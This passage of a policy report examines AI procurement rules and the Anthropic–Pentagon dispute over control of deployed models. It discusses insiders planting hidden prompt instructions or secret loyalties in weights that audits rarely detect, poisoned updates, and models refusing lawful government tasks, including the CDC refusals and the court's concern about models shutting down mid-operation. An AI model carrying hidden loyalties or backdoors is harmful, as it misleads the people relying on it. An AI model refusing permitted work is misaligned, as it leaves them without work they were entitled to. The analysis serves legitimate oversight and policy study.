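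GSA's earlier draft would also have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The Pentagon had made a similar demand of Anthropic, which refused. GSA dropped the license from its June draft, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and took comments until August.

GSA adopted the final version of the clause on September 28 through a "class deviation", and it took effect on October 19. The deviation makes the clause working policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It covers new contracts, and older ones only if the contracting officer adds it, according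 to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause takes precedence over a vendor's standard terms where the two conflict.

The contractor has to give notice at four points, which Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, set out between them:

- 30 calendar days before a material change, such as adding or replacing a model.
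- Five business days after a model's provider announces its retirement.
- Seven calendar days for a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers worse or less truthful.
- 72 hours after learning of a material violation of the clause, or after discovering a security incident that may affect government data.

Emergency changes have separate rules. The language on bias is much weaker than in June. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", and contractors now need only make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. GSA cannot amend M-26-04, which is a separate document.

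These duties fall on the contractor, who may know little more than the agency does about upcoming model changes. If Google had redirected the benefits agency's requests to a new model under such a contract, as it did to other customers on October 8, the contractor could not have given 30 days' warning, because Google announced the switch the same day. A developer's standard terms do not promise the contractor the notices it owes the agency, so Legal 500 advises contractors to write matching duties into their agreements with suppliers.

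The clause does require contractors to pass some duties down, but only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer. Its head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as quoted by Will. The principle makes sense for privacy, but it leaves a gap for updates. The developer never sees the agency's claims when the model runs on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS handles them, or on the agency's own servers. In both cases, the developer appears to owe nothing under the clause, even if it set every weight in the model.

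Agencies also get some powers that don't depend on notice, including running automated tests for bias and truthfulness and suspending use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed a suspension to last only until the contractor had fixed the problem. When an AI agent works in several steps, the contractor must make available a summary of the steps the system records. A caseworker could see from the summary that an agent had refused a claim without looking up the applicant's income. But a biased model would look up the income and record a plausible reason for refusing, and the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

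Contractors must also disclose whether anyone changed the model at a foreign government's request or to meet a foreign government's rules. This requirement would cover a model altered to favor Beijing, if the contractor learned of it, but not a change that the American government or the developer's chief executive had asked for.

If the agency ends a contract because the contractor breached it, the agency can recover the cost of removing the model, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order, the limit is $100,000, much more than a developer's standard cap would allow. But the contractor pays the agency and might recover very little from the developer.

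### Banks and medical devices

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how banks and other financial firms use technology suppliers since January 2025. A bank that relies on a developer-hosted model is almost certainly buying a service that DORA covers. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank's contract must include terms that go well beyond the standard agreements of Anthropic and OpenAI:

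- performance targets precise enough to measure
- a duty on the supplier to report anything that might seriously affect its ability to meet them
- rights for the bank and its regulator to inspect and audit the supplier
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps serving the bank while it moves elsewhere

The usefulness of the reporting duty depends on the targets. If the bank measures only uptime and response time, a model that starts refusing more loans in one district still meets every target, and the supplier has nothing to report. To catch this, the bank would have to set a target for wrong decisions and count them itself. The bank must also test, approve and record changes to its own systems, but it can do this only for changes it knows about.

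European supervisors oversee the suppliers they designate as critical and can impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. So when a bank used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon's cloud business was under this supervision but Anthropic was not.

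The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical AI before anyone makes them. Manufacturers normally need a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, they can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts. For software that flags likely strokes on brain scans, they might be:

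1. A description of the planned change, such as retraining the software on images from newer scanners.
2. A protocol for making it: which data the company will use, how it will retrain and test the software, and what score a new version must reach before release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without asking again. Any significant change outside the plan needs a new submission.

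The benefits agency and its contractor could similarly agree in advance which updates may go live and how many of the 500 old claims a new version may decide differently. But such a plan works only for someone who controls the model. A device maker that called a general-purpose model through an alias could not keep to its plan, because the developer would decide when the weights changed.

### The EU AI Act and American state laws

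If the benefits agency were in Europe, its agents would count as a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, because a public body would be using them to judge who is eligible for assistance. Before such a system goes into use, its provider, here probably the contractor, must check that it meets requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must repeat the check after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. These duties have not yet taken effect.

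The contractor does not know about changes made further up the supply chain. The Act helps a little by requiring a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it will give. The contractor could use that agreement to demand notice of prompt edits and filter changes.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep their technical documentation up to date and inform the companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, developers must guard against insiders as well as outside attackers, but mainly to stop them from stealing or releasing a model. Advice slanted to mislead a government might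 fall under "harmful manipulation", one of the risks that the code names, but forty extra refusals a week would not.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing insider tampering. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by people inside or outside the company. It must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state about any unauthorized modification of weights that results in death or injury.

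An insider could change a model's behavior without triggering any of these duties. A system prompt is not part of the weights, refusing a housing claim rarely causes a death that anyone could trace to the model, and a change that the chief executive orders is arguably not "unauthorized." The law has more force than the voluntary White House accord because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but customers cannot sue under it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

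California's new law also protects employees who report problems, but only if they work on safety risks and warn of a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. An engineer who objected to a prompt edit about housing claims would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct.

### Three changes tested against the rules

Most of the rules work well when a developer announces a model's retirement months ahead, for example in September for a December retirement. The contractor tells the agency within five business days, picks a replacement and gives 30 days' notice before installing it. A European bank can use its transition period, and a device maker can follow its plan or go back to the FDA. The customer gets time to test and to leave, though in most cases it cannot make the developer keep the old model running.

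Suppose an engineer adds a hidden instruction to a developer-hosted model, telling it to refuse more claims from one district. Under the GSA clause, this counts as a change that increases bias, so the contractor should give notice within seven days. But the contractor cannot report the edit if the only people who know about it are the engineer and perhaps a colleague who approved it as a minor fix. OpenAI's duty to email customers about a loss of functionality fails in the same way, because the staff who send those emails would not know about the edit either.

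Of the rules described here, DORA's audit right is the most likely to expose the edit, because an auditor could ask for the log of prompt changes. But an annual audit would come six months after the edit on average. By then, at 40 extra refusals a week, the agency would have refused about 1,000 valid claims. The auditor would also have to recognize the instruction as harmful.

Notice rules don't cover a secret loyalty that insiders trained into the weights before delivery, because nothing has changed since the customer accepted the model. The customer would have to rely on rules about the original product, such as the government's right to run automated tests. However, Lamerton and Roger's auditors found almost nothing in thousands of attempts unless they knew whom the model favored. OpenAI's guarantee that its services match their documentation might apply, if a customer could show that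 the loyalty existed.

California's duty to protect unreleased weights is the closest fit. A developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own published framework, so the attorney general could act on a security failure without proving what the model would have done, but only if someone first reported the failure.

### Remedies and proof

Contracts and laws also deter people, and an engineer who expects prison may decide not to tamper with the prompt. But notification, damages and prosecution help a victim only after someone has discovered the harm, and the delay can be long even when the evidence is good.

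Davis Lu, a software developer at an American manufacturer, hid code in his employer's network that locked out thousands of users when the company disabled his account in September 2019. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August. The case was unusually easy to prove because Lu had put his own initials in the name of the program, which checked whether his account was still active, and had searched for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. Similar sabotage hidden in an AI model's weights would be harder to prove because weights contain no readable code.

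The benefits agency would first have to show that its agents' decisions had changed, which about four weeks of refusals could establish. It would then have to show that the developer caused the change, rather than the contractor's prompt, the income database, rising rents or a different mix of applicants. To get past OpenAI's liability cap, it would also have to show gross negligence or willful misconduct. Intent would be hard to prove because an engineer could say the instruction was meant to catch fraud, but a developer that let the edit through without any review might still have been grossly negligent.

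The developer holds most of the evidence on cause and intent, including old prompts, filter settings, release logs and the model weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so an expert could in principle run an old version again, but its customers have no contractual right to require this. Arbitration also tends to give each side less access to the other's documents than a court would.

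The agency can lose its own records too. When a contract under the GSA clause ends, the contractor must delete government data, backups and any specially trained weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. After a security incident, the contractor has to preserve evidence for only 90 days. An agency that discovered the tilt a year after changing contractors might find that the previous contractor had properly destroyed the records the agency needed. The agency should keep its own copy of every request and reply, with the date and the model's name, and ask the contractor for the rest before the contract ends.

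A contract could make proof easier by requiring the developer to keep its prompts and release logs for several years, let a neutral expert inspect them if a dispute arises, and accept that missing records count against it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers this in its standard terms, and a small agency would have little chance of negotiating it.

The refused applicants are in the weakest position, because they have no contract with the developer or the contractor. They can appeal to the agency, but the deadline may pass before anyone learns that the model was at fault.

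## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over control of deployed models

The most important court case so far about a developer's control over deployed models also grew out of contract terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude while the military was using it. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's measures against the company and reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

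### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

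For more than a year, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

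Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold far more records than its staff could read, and a model could read all of them.

The Pentagon said it wanted neither use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little effect on the military. But Anthropic was worried about surveillance that the law might allow, and the Pentagon objected to any supplier deciding which lawful uses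 were acceptable.

### The threats and the designations

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that it was a danger.

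Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose so broad a ban.

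The Pentagon issued formal designations, dated March 3, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2011, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On March 4, the day Anthropic learned of them, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off

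Michael, who had led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations, also wrote the four-page memo, dated March 2, that contained the government's whole justification for the designation under the 2011 law. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that Claude could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

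Much of this would have been plausible for a model hosted by its developer. Anthropic cut off all users of Fable 5 in less than five hours that June. But nobody disputed in the California case that the military ran copies that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down, or that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Claude's weights did not change after deployment, so it could not drift as new data arrived. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything or affect the model, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

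Anthropic also could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. If an officer had used Claude for something the policy prohibited, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

These facts come mainly from two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and could have looked for a hidden connection. The government offered no evidence against the executives' account, and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found sabotage.

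The government's argument changed. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. They wrote that real-time access to deployed copies was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon).

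### The evidence about Anthropic's intentions

The government also cited several incidents as signs that Anthropic might use whatever control it had. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. This was an offer to relax a contractual rule, and Claude would have kept running whether or not anyone called, though a commander might reasonably object to making a phone call during an attack.

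In another incident, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software company that worked with the Pentagon. Michael did not name the executive or mention any attempt to stop the operation. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

In its briefs, the government repeatedly mentioned the prompts that commercial Claude had refused in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). During the contract negotiations, Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the problem was almost resolved.

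The CDC refusals suggest that a developer can obstruct lawful government work by accident, through choices it made earlier with other customers in mind. They are poor evidence of sabotage, because Anthropic did not aim them at the agency and helped fix them. Claude Gov did not have the safeguards that can intervene during use of the commercial version, but Anthropic still decided how to train it.

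### Judge Lin's ruling under the 2011 law

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that most of them were illegal. She decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered.

The 2011 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an adversary might use the supplier's products to sabotage a national security system, add hostile functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to put malware on classified networks, and the law's verbs describe "covert, hostile acts", according to the legal site Lawfare. Anthropic had stated its objections openly and in advance, and Lin found that the government had not explained why a company that refused terms in public would turn to secret sabotage.

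Lin also considered future versions of Claude. She accepted that a supplier could try to hide something in an update, but wrote that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could do the same. The Pentagon decided when to start using any new Claude model, so suspicion about future models was not urgent enough to justify acting without warning. The government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted weakness.

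The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was still negotiating the contract. The law requires the secretary to decide whether a milder measure would work, and Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

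The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went further and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their announcements, and Michael's memo listed its statements to the press among the reasons for the increased risk. Lin pointed out that the government had behaved as though it trusted Anthropic. It had threatened to compel the company's services, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model. She ruled that the government had also violated due process, because it acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond.

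Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in Anthropic's other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but a weaker reason to apply a law about an adversary's sabotage.

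### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under the 2018 law

Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2018 law in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets vital AI technology during a war.

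The judges recognized early that updates might matter. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued the same day, they asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them "or updates to them".

The appeals court heard arguments on May 19. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson criticized Hegseth's decision.

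On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented. Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

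Katsas took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Unlike the remote shutdown in Michael's memo, this kind of shutdown happens when a model's training or a built-in filter leads it to refuse a task. That can happen on a server with no outside connection, so the facts that disproved the memo's main claim don't rule out Katsas's concern.

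The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

### Why the courts differed

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
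| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2011 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who could pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main risk discussed | Secret sabotage, including through an update | Built-in restrictions that stop Claude during military work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | None before the government acted | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
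| Result | Designation and wider bans are illegal | Designation stands |

Under the 2018 law, the threat can come from any person, and the risks include someone manipulating a product's design to disrupt its use. The Pentagon could apply this definition to Anthropic without calling it an enemy. Whether a developer "manipulates" its own product by training it to refuse some tasks is debatable. Every major developer trains its models this way, so a broad reading of the law could let the Pentagon exclude almost any AI supplier it distrusted. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the law had rarely been used before and that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

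Both courts applied the same Constitution, so the wording of the laws cannot explain their disagreement about free speech. There is evidence both that the government was reacting to a contract dispute and that it was punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work, and the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected its contract terms. But a dispute about military contracts does not explain why Trump banned Claude at the housing finance regulator, or why Hegseth forbade contractors to have any dealings with Anthropic. Lin had to judge those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from military work.

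The courts also differed on how far to trust the government's judgment. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. Lin agreed that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she wanted some concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and found none.

### What isolation left in Anthropic's hands

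The California record shows that a customer can remove almost all of a developer's remote control by holding its own copy of the model. The military decided when to install new versions, and its installed version kept working throughout the dispute. But Anthropic still decided how to train the next model, and the Pentagon could examine only the finished product.

If a new model had been trained to refuse every request to rank possible targets, evaluators would find out from their first few test prompts on that subject. Rare refusals are harder to find. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 10,000 and evaluators try 5,000 prompts, there is about a 61% chance that they will see no refusals. If staff then sent the model 20,000 requests a day, they would get about two refusals daily, and one could come in the middle of an operation.

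Evaluators would find deliberately hidden behavior even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger's auditors almost never found a secret loyalty without knowing in advance whom it favored. In the California case, the government could have cited research like this to argue that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate. But that argument would have applied to every developer, and the government had already conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black box model.

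Replacing Anthropic does not solve this problem. The Pentagon's other suppliers also train their models out of its sight. One of them, xAI, changed Grok's political answers in 2025 in response to its owner's complaints. An "any lawful use" clause lets the military ask a model to do anything lawful, but it cannot ensure that the model will do it. The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

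The government's other complaint, as Lawfare describes it, was about "undisclosed guardrails", restrictions that Anthropic might build into Claude without telling the military. A contract could address part of this by requiring the developer to list the kinds of request it has trained the model to refuse, and to update the list for each new version. Evaluators could then test the model against the list, and commanders would know what not to rely on it for. A dishonest developer could leave something off, but accidental refusals like those the CDC encountered would be easier to find and fix.

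Disclosure would not settle whether a military model should refuse anything its users consider lawful. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If Claude Gov has the same training, a general might see it as a supplier's veto, while a citizen worried about a coup might see it as protection. A model that never refused would be more predictable in battle, but also more useful to an officer who called an illegal order lawful.

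### The state of the case

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing. If the full court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

For now both rulings stand. The government cannot enforce Trump's ban on civilian agencies using Claude, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, or the designation under the 2011 law, but the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the military's systems. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government had already appealed her March injunction, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

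A victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back to the Pentagon. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using the company's products, and it remains free to choose its suppliers. A victory would matter more to other developers, because the September ruling allows the Pentagon to treat limits built into a model as a supply chain risk, even if the developer cannot access or change the copy the military is running.
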